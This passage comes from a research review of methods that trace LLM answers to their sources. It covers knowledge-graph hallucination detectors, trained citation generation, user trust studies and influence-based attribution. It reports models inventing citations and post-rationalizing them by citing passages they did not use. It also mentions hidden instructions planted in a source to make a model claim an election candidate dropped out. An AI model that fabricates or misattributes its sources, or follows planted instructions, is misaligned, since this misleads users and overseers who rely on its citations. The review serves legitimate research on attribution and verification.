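Answer F1 rose by 13.0 to 14.5 points over the model's first answers, mostly in the first round of revision. Some of that gain may come from simply asking the model to try again. Revision also can't recover a correct answer that is missing from the subgraph.

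KG-Guard has a more basic limitation for tracing because it predicts whether an answer is correct but doesn't identify the facts that support or contradict it. A correct answer from the model's memory counts as a success, even if no path in the graph leads to it.

### Reading the model's attention

Two other detectors use the answering model's attention weights, so they work only when the user can run the model directly. These weights determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Each layer of the model has several "heads" that calculate separate sets of weights in parallel.

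LUCID, the detector that Zhu and colleagues built, measures how much attention the answer pays to each entity and relation in the subgraph. For an entity *e*, let *T*ₑ be the tokens of its name and *A* the tokens of the answer. In layer *l* and head *h*, the entity's score is the average

α(*e*, *l*, *h*) = (1 / (|*T*ₑ| · |*A*|)) Σ over *a* in *A*, *t* in *T*ₑ of α(*a*, *t*, *l*, *h*)

Each entity has a list of scores, one for every head. Each relation has a similar list, plus a number for how close its wording is to the question's. A graph neural network combines these features to estimate the probability that the answer contains a hallucination.

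Zhu and colleagues trained LUCID on answers from one question-answering system, Readi, to CWQ questions. They tested it on all nine combinations of three other question sets and three systems, and its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.81. LUCID beat all 15 baselines in every combination on the average of accuracy, AUROC and correlation with the human labels, but its lead over the best of them was only 0.8 to 2.2 points. Replacing the attention scores with random numbers made it much worse, and replacing the graph network with one that ignores edges also lowered its scores.

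A detector with modest accuracy can still save money. Zhu and colleagues had a small model answer every question, and sent only the answers that LUCID flagged as risky to a much larger model. On one question set, the small model got 69.2% right and the large one 77.0%. The combination got 76.3% right, for $11.00 instead of $31.13. Across all nine combinations, this approach cut costs by 55.4% on average and came within about 1% of the large model's accuracy.

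Li and colleagues designed GGA to explain errors as well as detect them. It uses two measures. The first, path reliance degree (PRD), compares attention to the shortest path between question and answer with attention to everything else:

PRD = average over layers, heads and answer tokens of (attention to path − attention to other tokens)

A value near 1 means that attention has collapsed onto the path. The second measure, semantic alignment score (SAS), tests whether the model's internal state stays close to the retrieved facts. It compares the internal vector *h*ₜ of each of the *T* answer tokens with the vector *g*ᵢ of each triple on or near the path, and keeps the closest match:

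SAS = (1/*T*) Σₜ maxᵢ cos(*h*ₜ, *g*ᵢ)

A low score suggests that the answer has drifted away from the subgraph.

The data came from MetaQA-1hop, a set of film questions that each require a single fact. Li and colleagues divided 5,000 answers from Llama 2 7B at the median of each measure and calculated the share of hallucinated answers in each group.

| | High SAS | Low SAS |
|---|---|---|
| High PRD | 9.5% | 10.9% |
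| Low PRD | 5.0% | 22.2% |

Drift fits the theory, since errors are more common when SAS is low. Attention to the path is less straightforward. When SAS is high, concentrating on the path goes with nearly twice as many errors, but when SAS is low, it goes with half as many. That makes PRD a weak warning sign by itself, as the detector's AUROC confirms:

| Features | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
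| PRD | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| SAS | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| PRD and SAS | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| PRD, SAS and six features of the answer's text | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The text features, such as the answer's length and its number of commas, account for most of GGA's lead over guessing, and they don't depend on the graph. Li and colleagues don't report how well these features work alone.

GGA also relies on the correct answer, which a real user wouldn't know in advance, to define the "shortest path" in these tests. A working version could use the path to the model's own answer instead, but PRD and SAS would then measure something different, and these results might not apply.

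### Letting the database compute the answer

These detectors wouldn't be needed to find out which facts the model used if the model didn't choose the answer. In *GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026), a language model writes a query in SPARQL, a language for searching graphs, and a database runs the query and returns the answer.

The database also records how it reached each answer, which database researchers call how-provenance. Every statement in the graph has an identifier. The record multiplies the identifiers of statements used together and adds alternative derivations. In an invented example, the graph contains three statements:

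| Identifier | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ | (clinic, directed by, Dr Rao) | Annual report |
| *f*₂ | (clinic, located in, Leeds) | Annual report |
| *f*₃ | (clinic, located in, Leeds) | Newspaper |

The user asks, "In which city is the clinic that Dr Rao directs?" The query looks for something that Dr Rao directs and returns its location. The database returns "Leeds" with the record

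*f*₁ · *f*₂ + *f*₁ · *f*₃ = *f*₁ · (*f*₂ + *f*₃)

Both derivations need *f*₁, while either *f*₂ or *f*₃ is enough for the location. Setting every identifier to 1 gives 2, the number of derivations. If the newspaper is unreliable, setting *f*₃ to 0 gives 1 · (1 + 0) = 1, so one derivation remains. If Dr Rao doesn't direct the clinic, setting *f*₁ to 0 gives 0, so the answer has no support.

This record is more dependable than a citation written by a language model because it comes from the computation itself, but it covers only the steps inside the database. El Amrani and Galárraga build their graphs from text, so a language model still has to extract the statements. The model also quotes the words each statement came from, and a program finds their exact position in the source. A reader can then trace an answer through its record to the statements, and from each statement to the text.

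They tried this on 200 questions from each of two benchmarks whose questions require several facts. The system produced a complete trace for 193 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 118 from MuSiQue. These figures say little about new questions, since the model that built the graphs and wrote the queries had access to the expected answers and the right passages. A complete trace isn't necessarily a correct one, either. El Amrani and Galárraga found three kinds of error by inspecting individual cases:

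- **Extraction.** Asked which country the director of the film *Meesaya Murukku* is from, the system correctly answered India. But the word "Indian" in the cited text described the film, not the director.
- **Entity matching.** The graph contained the birth date of a man's father, but under a different identifier from the one that linked father and son. The query couldn't connect them and returned nothing.
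- **Query writing.** Asked when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* closed, the system correctly answered 1986. The query never checked that the company it looked up, Acornsoft, had published the game.

The extraction and query errors were visible in the trace, but someone had to read it to catch them. The entity-matching error produced no answer, so there was no trace to read, and finding the error required inspecting the graph and the query directly.

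### Checking against a patient's records

The same approach can check text that a model has already written. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *CuraView*, check hospital discharge summaries against a separate graph for each patient. A language model builds the graph from the patient's diagnoses, medications, test results and other records. For each sentence in the summary, CuraView retrieves the 20 most relevant entities and their neighbors, and a second model assigns one of four grades:

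- **E1:** the records explicitly support the sentence.
- **E2:** they support it indirectly, as when long-term use of metformin suggests diabetes.
- **E3:** they don't support it.
- **E4:** they contradict it.

The quality of the graph matters a lot. In one case, the standard extraction prompt created 240 entities, including three nodes for the same patient. A prompt adapted to medical records created 58 entities, with one node for the patient. The adapted prompts raised detection F1 from 0.553 to 0.791.

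For the main test, a language model inserted errors into real summaries, for example by changing "pneumonia" to "tuberculosis". The test set had 1,103 sentences from 50 patients. A 14-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned for the task, had an F1 of 0.831 on contradictions. It caught 90.9% of them, and 76.5% of its flags were correct. Without fine-tuning, its F1 was 0.554.

Two baselines that used no graph scored 0.639 and 0.631, but they used a different model, Qwen3-Plus, without fine-tuning. When CuraView also used Qwen3-Plus, its F1 for unsupported and contradicted sentences together was 0.658. Most of CuraView's lead therefore seems to come from training rather than from the graph.

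Inserted errors may also differ from the ones that models make. Ye and colleagues ran CuraView on 25 summaries written by Meditron-7B, a medical language model. CuraView flagged 45 of 154 sentences and classified 38 of those 45 as invented facts, though no doctor checked these flags. In the main test, its F1 for recognizing invented facts was only 0.111, so it may be weakest on the most common kind of error.

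### When a fact is missing from the graph

CuraView also flagged a correct sentence about a patient receiving intravenous fluids. The discharge instructions implied the treatment, but the procedure records didn't list it. Any check against a knowledge graph risks this mistake, because a claim's absence from the graph shows that it is false only if the graph is complete, which is rare.

Missing facts can also make questions harder to answer, depending on where the gaps are. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed up to 30% of the facts from the subgraphs for 1,050 questions and tested 13 systems. Removing facts close to the answer lowered F1 by 10.3 to 21.3 points, compared with 1.9 to 12.1 points when facts were removed at random. When they removed facts attached to the entities in the question but not to the answer, most systems' scores changed little and one rose by 24.1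 points, presumably because there were fewer distracting facts. The share of facts missing from a graph is therefore a poor predictor of how reliable its answers will be.

One reply is to report missing facts separately from contradicted ones. CuraView graded the sentence about fluids E3 (unsupported) rather than E4 (contradicted). With these grades, a hospital could review contradictions immediately and unsupported statements later. This makes false alarms less disruptive, but someone still has to work out which unsupported statements are true.

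Another option is to use a better graph. Lavrinovics and colleagues suggest a specialized medical graph such as PrimeKG for the questions on which Wikidata did badly. Sawczyn and colleagues propose retrieving a larger subgraph when the first one lacks the answer, which would fix gaps in retrieval but not in the graph itself.

A system can also try to fill the gap while it answers. Generate-on-Graph (GoG) has a language model supply the missing fact from memory. TGComplete, the alternative that Kang and colleagues propose, searches Wikipedia for the fact, checks whether the passages support it and leaves the gap open if they don't. To compare the two, Kang and colleagues used graphs from which facts needed for the answers had been deleted at random, so they knew what was missing. These are the results for 300 CWQ questions at the higher of two deletion rates:

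| | GoG | TGComplete |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 39.3% | 38.3% |
| Facts added | 507 | 158 |
| Added facts that match a deleted one | 2.6% | 15.2% |
| Added facts that a passage supports | 2.3% | 16.8% |

TGComplete added far fewer facts, and a larger share of them were right. It did this with no detectable loss of accuracy. Still, most of its additions did not match any deleted fact, and about a quarter of the facts it rejected were correct.

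Those rejections are hard to avoid, because text often doesn't confirm what a graph contains. Kang and colleagues searched all 6,040 Wikipedia articles in their collection for passages that supported the correct facts the two systems had proposed. They found none for 76% to 96% of these facts, depending on the system and question set. They required a single passage to state the whole fact, so evidence spread over several passages didn't count.

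Kang and colleagues argue that leaving gaps open loses few correct answers, since over 95% of GoG's correct answers didn't depend on an unsupported addition. On the CWQ questions in the table, however, that figure includes the 30.5% of correct answers that the model apparently gave from memory. Leaving a gap open keeps a doubtful fact out of the graph, but it doesn't stop the model from answering from memory.

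## The case for having the model state its sources as it writes

Most of the methods above look for evidence after the model has finished its answer. The model could instead name its sources as it writes, linking each sentence to the text it is based on. A checker would then not have to search for the source, a step where it can make mistakes, and developers could train the model to write better links. Prompting alone works badly, as the citation test described earlier showed.

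### Labeling how a sentence uses its source

The task in *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) is to trace each sentence of a finished text to individual source sentences and identify how it relates to each one. Later work uses the paper's labels to have models cite sources as they write. The examples below use the clinic source: "The clinic opened in 2015. It moved to Leeds in 2019. Dr Rao directs it."

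| Label | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Copies all or part of the source's wording | "Dr Rao directs the clinic." |
| Compression | Summarizes or paraphrases the source | "After opening in 2015, the clinic moved to Leeds." |
| Inference | States something that follows from the source | "The clinic was about four years old when it moved." |
| Others | Anything else, such as negation | "Dr Rao does not direct the clinic." |

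A sentence can have several links with different labels. The labels could help a checker choose how to check each link. A program can confirm a quotation by comparing two strings, but a verifier or a person has to follow the reasoning behind an inference.

The TROVE dataset contains 4,388 English and 811 Chinese sentences from existing collections of summaries and answers. GPT-4o proposed links between these sentences and their sources, and eight graduate students corrected them. Of the 11 models tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro did best when a search step first narrowed the candidate sentences. Its F1 was 65% for finding the right source sentences and 39% for finding and labeling them correctly.

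Inference was hard to tell from compression. When the correct label was inference, GPT-4o chose compression 46% of the time and inference 44% of the time. When it chose inference, it was right only 31% of the time. The annotators also disagreed at times. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.60 to 0.74 for the source sentences and 0.49 to 0.62 for the labels. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore come from an unclear boundary between the labels.

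Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that TROVE also contains no hallucinations, because its texts come from existing datasets rather than directly from language models. It tests whether a model can find a sentence's source, but not whether the model can detect that a sentence has no source.

### Training a model to write the links

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, train a model to write these links along with its answer. After each sentence, the model writes a tag with one or more provenance triples. A triple in a knowledge graph states a fact, but a provenance triple is a pointer:

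(document, sentence, relation)

Each triple gives a document number, a sentence number and a relation, which is quotation, compression or inference. Numbering starts at 0, so the triple (0, 2, quotation) attached to "Dr Rao directs the clinic" would point to the third sentence of the first document. Wei and colleagues dropped another relation, "others", because it was rare and too vague to train on.

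The ReFInE dataset builds on an existing set of questions with long answers drawn from several documents. GPT-4o generated triples for each answer sentence, and three annotators removed or repaired badly formed examples. Three experts then checked whether the cited sentences fully supported the answer and whether the labels were right. Answers have 7.6 triples on average. The paper reports 12,540 and 5,256 "instances" in its two training sets and 4,838 in its test set. These are probably counts of triples, since the reported percentages of correctly formatted answers fit a test set of 658 answers.

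Training starts from Qwen3-8B, an open-weights model with 8 billion parameters, and has two stages:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learns to reproduce the reference answers and their tags. For question *Q*, documents *D* and reference answer *A*\*, training minimizes −Σ log *p*(*A*\* | *Q*, *D*), summed over the examples.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes several answers to each question and a program scores them. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

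The score, or reward, combines the quality of the answer with the quality of its links:

*R* = α*R*_sim + β*R*_prov

To calculate *R*_sim, a program matches each sentence the model wrote to the reference sentence closest in meaning. It then scores how much wording the two share in the same order, using ROUGE-L. A sentence with no close match gets 0, and *R*_sim is the average score over all the sentences the model wrote.

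*R*_prov starts from the reference instead. For each reference sentence, the program finds the closest sentence the model wrote and compares their triples. If the model's set is *P* and the reference set is *P*\*, then

precision = |*P* ∩ *P*\*| / |*P*|, recall = |*P* ∩ *P*\*| / |*P*\*|

and *R*_prov is the average F1 over all reference sentences, again with 0 where there is no close match. This penalizes the model for leaving out a sentence that the reference contains.

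A triple counts only if all three parts match. Suppose the reference links a sentence to two source sentences and labels both links as compression. If the model cites both source sentences but labels one link as inference, only one triple matches, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5.

Neither part of the reward tests whether a cited sentence supports what the model wrote. Suppose the reference answer is "The clinic opened in 2015" and links to the first source sentence. If the model writes "The clinic opened in Leeds in 2015" with the same triple, it gets a perfect provenance score and a ROUGE-L of 0.83, even though the source doesn't support the detail about Leeds. Wei and colleagues say the reward penalizes citations that fail to support a claim, but it does this only indirectly, by comparing the answer with the reference.

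### How good the links are

Wei and colleagues compared GenProve with 14 other models, which received instructions and one worked example. The table shows some of the results. ROUGE-L measures how close the answers were to the reference answers. Three people rated the links in a sample of 200 questions.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Provenance F1 | Links as rated by people (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 57.3 | 51.2 | 3.83 |
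| GLM-4.5 | 49.8 | 44.6 | 2.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 42.9 | 3.23 |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.9 | 41.2 | 2.91 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 51.8 | 32.5 | 2.63 |
| GPT-5 | 41.8 | 17.9 | 3.17 |

GenProve came first on all three measures, with a much smaller model than GLM-4.5. But it had trained on answers and labels from the same dataset, so it had also learned patterns specific to that dataset. This seems to matter, because GPT-5 had a lower F1 than five models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters, yet people rated its links third best of the 15. GPT-5 seems to have given reasonable links that differed from the reference.

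Supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all the improvement in F1, raising it from 32.5 to 50.5. Reinforcement learning added only 0.7 points, although it raised the overall rating that a language model gave the answers and links from 2.62 to 3.14 out of 5. Rewarding only the links raised F1 to 60.3 but lowered ROUGE-L to 38.7, so in this setup improving the links made the answers worse.

Finding the right document is much easier than finding the right sentence. When only the document had to match, GenProve's F1 was 92.4. Most of the remaining difficulty is with sentences that do more than copy:

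| Model | Quotation F1 | Compression F1 | Inference F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 65.3 | 25.8 | 29.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50.8 | 10.9 | 14.9 |
| GLM-4.5 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | 27.4 | 14.8 | 3.6 |

Wei and colleagues call this a "reasoning gap", but the main divide is between quoting and everything else, since GenProve did slightly worse on compression than on inference. Gemini's low scores on inference may understate how often it finds the right evidence, because it gets no credit if it finds the right sentence but labels the link compression. The TROVE results show that this confusion is common. Still, readers need links most for paraphrases and inferences, since they can find a quotation with a text search.

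Wei and colleagues' experiments show that a model can learn to write better links to its sources during generation, but not that these links are better than the ones a good checker would find later. They didn't take the same answers and trace them afterward with a separate model. They also don't report how often the answers contained unsupported claims, so it isn't known whether learning to cite made the model hallucinate less.

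### When the model invents the link

A link written by a model is still generated text, so the model can make it up as easily as it can make up the claim. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, develop a formal version of this objection. In their example, a user asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. If the study exists, an honest model reports its conclusion. If it doesn't, an honest model declines to answer. But a model that sees only the question *q* has to respond with the same probabilities π in both cases. Honesty with a margin of error ε would require both

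π(correct answer | *q*) ≥ 1 − ε and π(declining | *q*) ≥ 1 − ε

These two probabilities add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is greater than 1 if ε is below 0.5, so no model can then satisfy both conditions.

Giving the model retrieved documents removes this obstacle, since it can check whether they include the study. Mason and Anand argue that training may still fail to make the model honest. If a supervisor lacks the resources to look up a citation, a real one and an invented one receive the same reward, so training doesn't favor the real one. Adding more judges doesn't help if each receives only what the previous one passed on.

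A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its citations are real. Mason and Anand measured how uncertain models were about each token they generated, which usually helped to identify made-up answers. But models were more certain when inventing a citation than when giving a real one. Producing a plausible author and year is easier than recalling the details of a real paper.

One proposed remedy, "provenance binding", attaches a source to each claim as structured data that a program can check. The model can still supply a false link, but someone can detect it because it leads either nowhere or to a source that doesn't support the claim.

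Mason and Anand tested only a small part of this idea. They gave four models 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, and used different signals to choose which answers to verify. When they could verify 30% of the answers, choosing them by token uncertainty gave an accuracy of 90.2%, and adding a check that cited works existed raised this to 91.8%. When they could verify only 10%, adding the check lowered accuracy slightly, from 81.7% to 81.1%. The check didn't test whether the works supported the claims.

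The objection is weaker for a system like GenProve, because its sources are in the prompt and a program can easily check the links. It can confirm that document 0 has a sentence 2, display that sentence and test whether a supposed quotation matches it. But suppose the model writes "The clinic opened in Leeds" with the triple (0, 1, inference). The triple points to a real sentence, "It moved to Leeds in 2019", so the link passes every test that doesn't involve judging meaning. A verifier still has to decide whether the sentence supports the claim, and can make all the errors described earlier. Even a sentence that does support the claim may not be one the model used.

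Structured links therefore spare the verifier a search, but it must still judge whether the cited sentence supports the claim. They can also create false alarms if the verifier reads only the cited sentence, because a model may attach the wrong link to a correct claim. Wei and colleagues found such errors in GenProve's output, along with missing tags and tags separated from their sentences. Searching the rest of the source when a link fails would avoid some of these false alarms, but it would bring back the search that the links were meant to replace.

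### What readers do with the links

If no program checks the links between claims and sources, readers have to, and most don't. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. Participants checked the citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and just holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking.

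Participants had less trust in the answers they checked. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have chosen to check answers they already doubted, and the experiment doesn't show which. It also didn't measure whether the answers were right, so it's unclear whether the extra trust was deserved.

Some participants saw random citations taken from other people's questions. According to the abstract, even these increased trust, but the body of the paper gives less support for this. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. The direct comparison with uncited answers covers only the random citations that people checked, and there was no significant difference (7.55 against 7.73).

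More detailed links might make people more careful. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested this with an interface that splits both an answer and its source papers into claims and matches them. It highlights the answer's claims, shows the matching claims and evidence from the papers, and lists relevant claims missing from the answer. A program makes these matches after the model has answered, so the study tests how people use detailed links rather than how well a model writes them.

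The participants were 26 scientists and research engineers at NASA. Each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and an interface with ordinary source links for the other, in random order, and had about 20 minutes for each. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance on the model by how little participants changed the draft:

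reliance = 1 − LD(*x*, *y*) / max(|*x*|, |*y*|)

Here *x* is the draft and *y* is the edited version, both without common words such as "the". LD is the number of words you would have to add, delete or replace to turn *x* into *y*. A score of 1 means no changes.

| Measure | Source links | PaperTrail | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
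| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.53 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

PaperTrail lowered people's trust but didn't detectably change how much they edited. Over half the participants mentioned a lack of time, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant said the time limit made them rely on the AI more and spend less time checking its output. People might behave differently if the tool were faster and the paper were their own.

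The reliance score is also a poor measure of whether people caught errors. Correcting one wrong number in a draft of 150 content words would lower it by less than 0.01, while rewriting a correct paragraph for style would lower it a lot. Someone who checked every claim and found nothing wrong would score 1. The study didn't plant errors in the drafts or count the errors people fixed, so it can't show whether PaperTrail helped people catch any.

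Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured this in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 people to judge 15 short AI answers about three articles on wildlife conservation, after deliberately making about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, one saw the three paragraphs that best matched each answer, and one saw another model's explanation of the answer. The first two columns below give the reported results. The last two are calculated from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

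| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgment | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | about 74% | about 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | about 81% | about 84% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | about 41% | about 98% |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but they differed greatly in the errors they missed. Those who read the model's explanations accepted most of the wrong answers. They also trusted the AI that produced the answers more than the other groups did, although they didn't trust the explanations more than the other groups trusted the article or paragraphs. Part of this effect comes from the prompt, which told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, though the model sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway.

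People caught errors about as well with the paragraphs as with the full article, and took less time. The paragraphs may work less well for answers that summarize several parts of a text. For those answers, people were most accurate with the full article, though its lead over the paragraphs wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

A trace can help people catch errors efficiently if it shows them the relevant text and they read it. Irons and colleagues tried to ensure that participants had read the supporting information by excluding articles for which they had hardly opened it. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants didn't have to open the links in cited answers, and they ignored more than 90% of them. People might use a tool more if it displays the source sentence beside the claim than if it puts the sentence behind a numbered link.

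None of these studies tested relation labels. Like the paragraphs, GenProve's links lead to source text, but a label such as "inference" also indicates that the claim follows from that text, much as the explanations did. Wei and colleagues themselves warn that labeled links could make people trust answers too much. Their three labels include none for a source sentence that contradicts the answer, and in the earlier experiment by Chu and colleagues, it was highlighting such sentences that helped people reject bad claims.

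## Whether a supporting passage shows where the claim came from

A passage can fully support a claim that the model generated from memory. This is true whether the model itself linked the claim to the passage, as in GenProve, or a checker made the link afterward. Comparing texts can't show how the model produced the answer, although Liang and Wang call the links that HART retrieves causal.

Whether a claim's origin matters depends on what the link to a passage is for. Someone auditing a summary of a contract only needs to know that the contract contains the clause, not whether the model drew on that clause or on a similar one in its training data.

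Suppose a web page says that Dr Rao directs the clinic, and two models with that page in their prompts give the same answer, one relying on the page and the other on memory. A month later Dr Patel takes over and someone updates the page. Given the new version, the first model will name Dr Patel, but the second may still name Dr Rao. The page supported both models' original answers equally, so a support check could not have predicted which model would fail. Worledge and colleagues argue that many applications need both kinds of attribution, and that researchers should develop them together.

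### Correct citations that the model may not have used

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. They call it faithful only if the document also causally influenced the statement. This is stricter than the usual definition of faithfulness, which requires only consistency with the source. A model that answers from memory and then looks for a passage to cite is "post-rationalizing".

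To test for this behavior, they had Command R+, a model designed for RAG, answer questions from five passages and cite them. They then copied a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of another passage and ran the model again. The bare phrase supports nothing, so a model that cites passages for their content should ignore it. Among the new answers that repeated the phrase, 57% cited the altered passage if it was relevant but previously uncited, 55% if the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% if it was random.

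Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control with nothing planted. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

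The control, in which nothing is planted, matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If every citation in the new answer counts, the model cited all of these passages in the control and 79% to 90% of them after the planting, so the high rate doesn't show that the planted words attracted citations. For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate is zero, so the planted words account for the whole effect. In these passages, planting moved the citation for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better.

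Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but the test measures only how often four copied words can attract a citation. A model that always answered from memory and then cited the passage with the best support would pass every time, although none of its citations would be faithful. Another model might take its answer from the Ledger article and cite the wrong passage only because of the decoy. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer.

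van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B instead. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence. If *d* is the difference between the model's scores for "[" and for a period, the effect of a copied activation is

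(*d*_patched − *d*_irrelevant) / (*d*_relevant − *d*_irrelevant)

so 0 means no effect and 1 means the model is as inclined to cite as it was with the relevant document.

The citation depended heavily on whether "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. This suggests that the decision to cite is partly separate from the process that produces the answer. But the irrelevant documents were random facts about other subjects, so matching the name was enough to tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones. A harder test would use a document about Uganda that never mentions its capital.

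### Removing passages and measuring the change

*ContextCite* measures influence directly. It removes random sets of sentences from the source and calculates how likely the model would be to generate its original answer from what remains. Let *v*ᵢ be 1 if sentence *i* is still there and 0 if not, and let *f*(*v*) be the probability of the original answer. ContextCite fits the approximation

log(*f*(*v*) / (1 − *f*(*v*))) ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

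and uses the weight *w*ᵢ as the score for sentence *i*. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random removals were enough to score 98 sentences, and two of them explained nearly all the variation.

Random removal also helps when a fact appears more than once in the source. Suppose two sentences state that Dr Rao directs the clinic, and the left side of the formula falls by *D* only when both are missing. Removing one sentence at a time would give each a score of 0. If each sentence is kept with probability 1/2, the expected fall is *D*/2 when the first is missing and 0 when it is present. An ordinary linear fit therefore gives each sentence a weight of *D*/2. Random removal doesn't help if the other copy of the fact is in the model's memory, because ContextCite can't remove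 that copy.

The tests covered Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on Wikipedia articles, questions that need several documents, and news stories. Removing ContextCite's top-scoring sentences consistently lowered the probability of the answer at least as much as removing those chosen by attention, gradients or similarity in meaning. Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

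Knowing where a claim came from can also improve a check for support. In the same paper, Llama-3-8B judged its own answers to 2,000 questions better when it saw only the sentences ContextCite had selected than when it saw the whole source, though the shorter text alone may have helped. In another test in the paper, the source contained planted hidden instructions, such as an order to say that a candidate had dropped out of an election. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. Someone investigating such an answer needs to find the text that caused it, even though that text is not evidence for the claim.

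Repeating the removals for every answer is expensive. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), members of the same group do most of them in advance. Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each attention head in a given model and scores a source *s* as

score(*s*) = Σ over layers *l* and heads *h* of θ_*lh* · Attn_*lh*(*s*)

Attn_*lh*(*s*) is the attention from the answer to *s* in that head, and θ_*lh* is a weight learned from removals on training examples. In one example, a model reports the length of an American football player's shortest field goal. One head attends to the three distances in the text, while two others attend to apparently unrelated words. Averaging all the heads would mix these together. AT2 performs about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every answer, with a fraction of the computation.

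*Tokengeist* (2026) applies both approaches to long conversations with agents, tracing a result back through earlier turns. ContextCite needed 64 passes over the conversation for each call, while attention needed one. On a set of customer-service tasks, ContextCite was slightly better at recovering the links between steps for two of the four models tested, with F1 scores of 54% and 55% compared with 50% and 52% for attention.

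### Reading the source from the model's internal state

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained one to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory. The difficulty is getting reliable labels, so they built a dataset, AttriWiki, in which only one of the two sources should be available:

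- If the model could name something without help, such as a person or a town, they deleted the name from a Wikipedia passage and had the model supply it. The answer had to come from memory.
- If the model couldn't name it, they left the name in the passage. The answer had to come from the context.

The probe combines the activation vectors *h*_*l* from all layers and estimates the probability that the answer came from memory:

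*p* = σ(*w* · Σ_*l* α_*l* *h*_*l* + *b*)

The layer weights α_*l*, the vector *w* and the constant *b* are learned. At the first word of the answer, this probe had a macro F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 on three models. A more complex version that used the end of the name reached 0.96. Some of this performance may come from the wording of the passages, since classifiers given only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.68.

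A more serious concern is that the probe might only detect whether the answer appears in the prompt. Brink and colleagues tested this by placing the correct answer in an unrelated paragraph, so the model still had to rely on memory. The simpler probe's score fell to 0.72, and the more complex probe's fell to 0.54, which is close to guessing. The simpler probe therefore detects more than the answer's presence in the prompt, but it is much less reliable when that presence is misleading.

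The dispute centers on questions where the model knows the answer and the passage also states it. On these, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. Brink and colleagues take this as evidence that models prefer the context, but there are no independent labels to check the attributions against. They had a clearer check on questions where the passage contradicted the model's memory, because the answer shows which source the model followed. The probe scored 0.77 to 0.81 on those questions.

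They also tested whether an answer's origin helps predict errors. When the model knew the answer but had an irrelevant passage, answers that the probe traced to the passage were wrong up to about 70% more often than those it traced to memory. When the model needed the passage, answers traced to memory were wrong about 30% more often. These increases are relative, so a 70% increase would raise an error rate from 20% to 34%. Using the wrong source may not cause the errors, since difficult questions could lead the model both to use the wrong source and to answer incorrectly. Many answers from the right source were also wrong.

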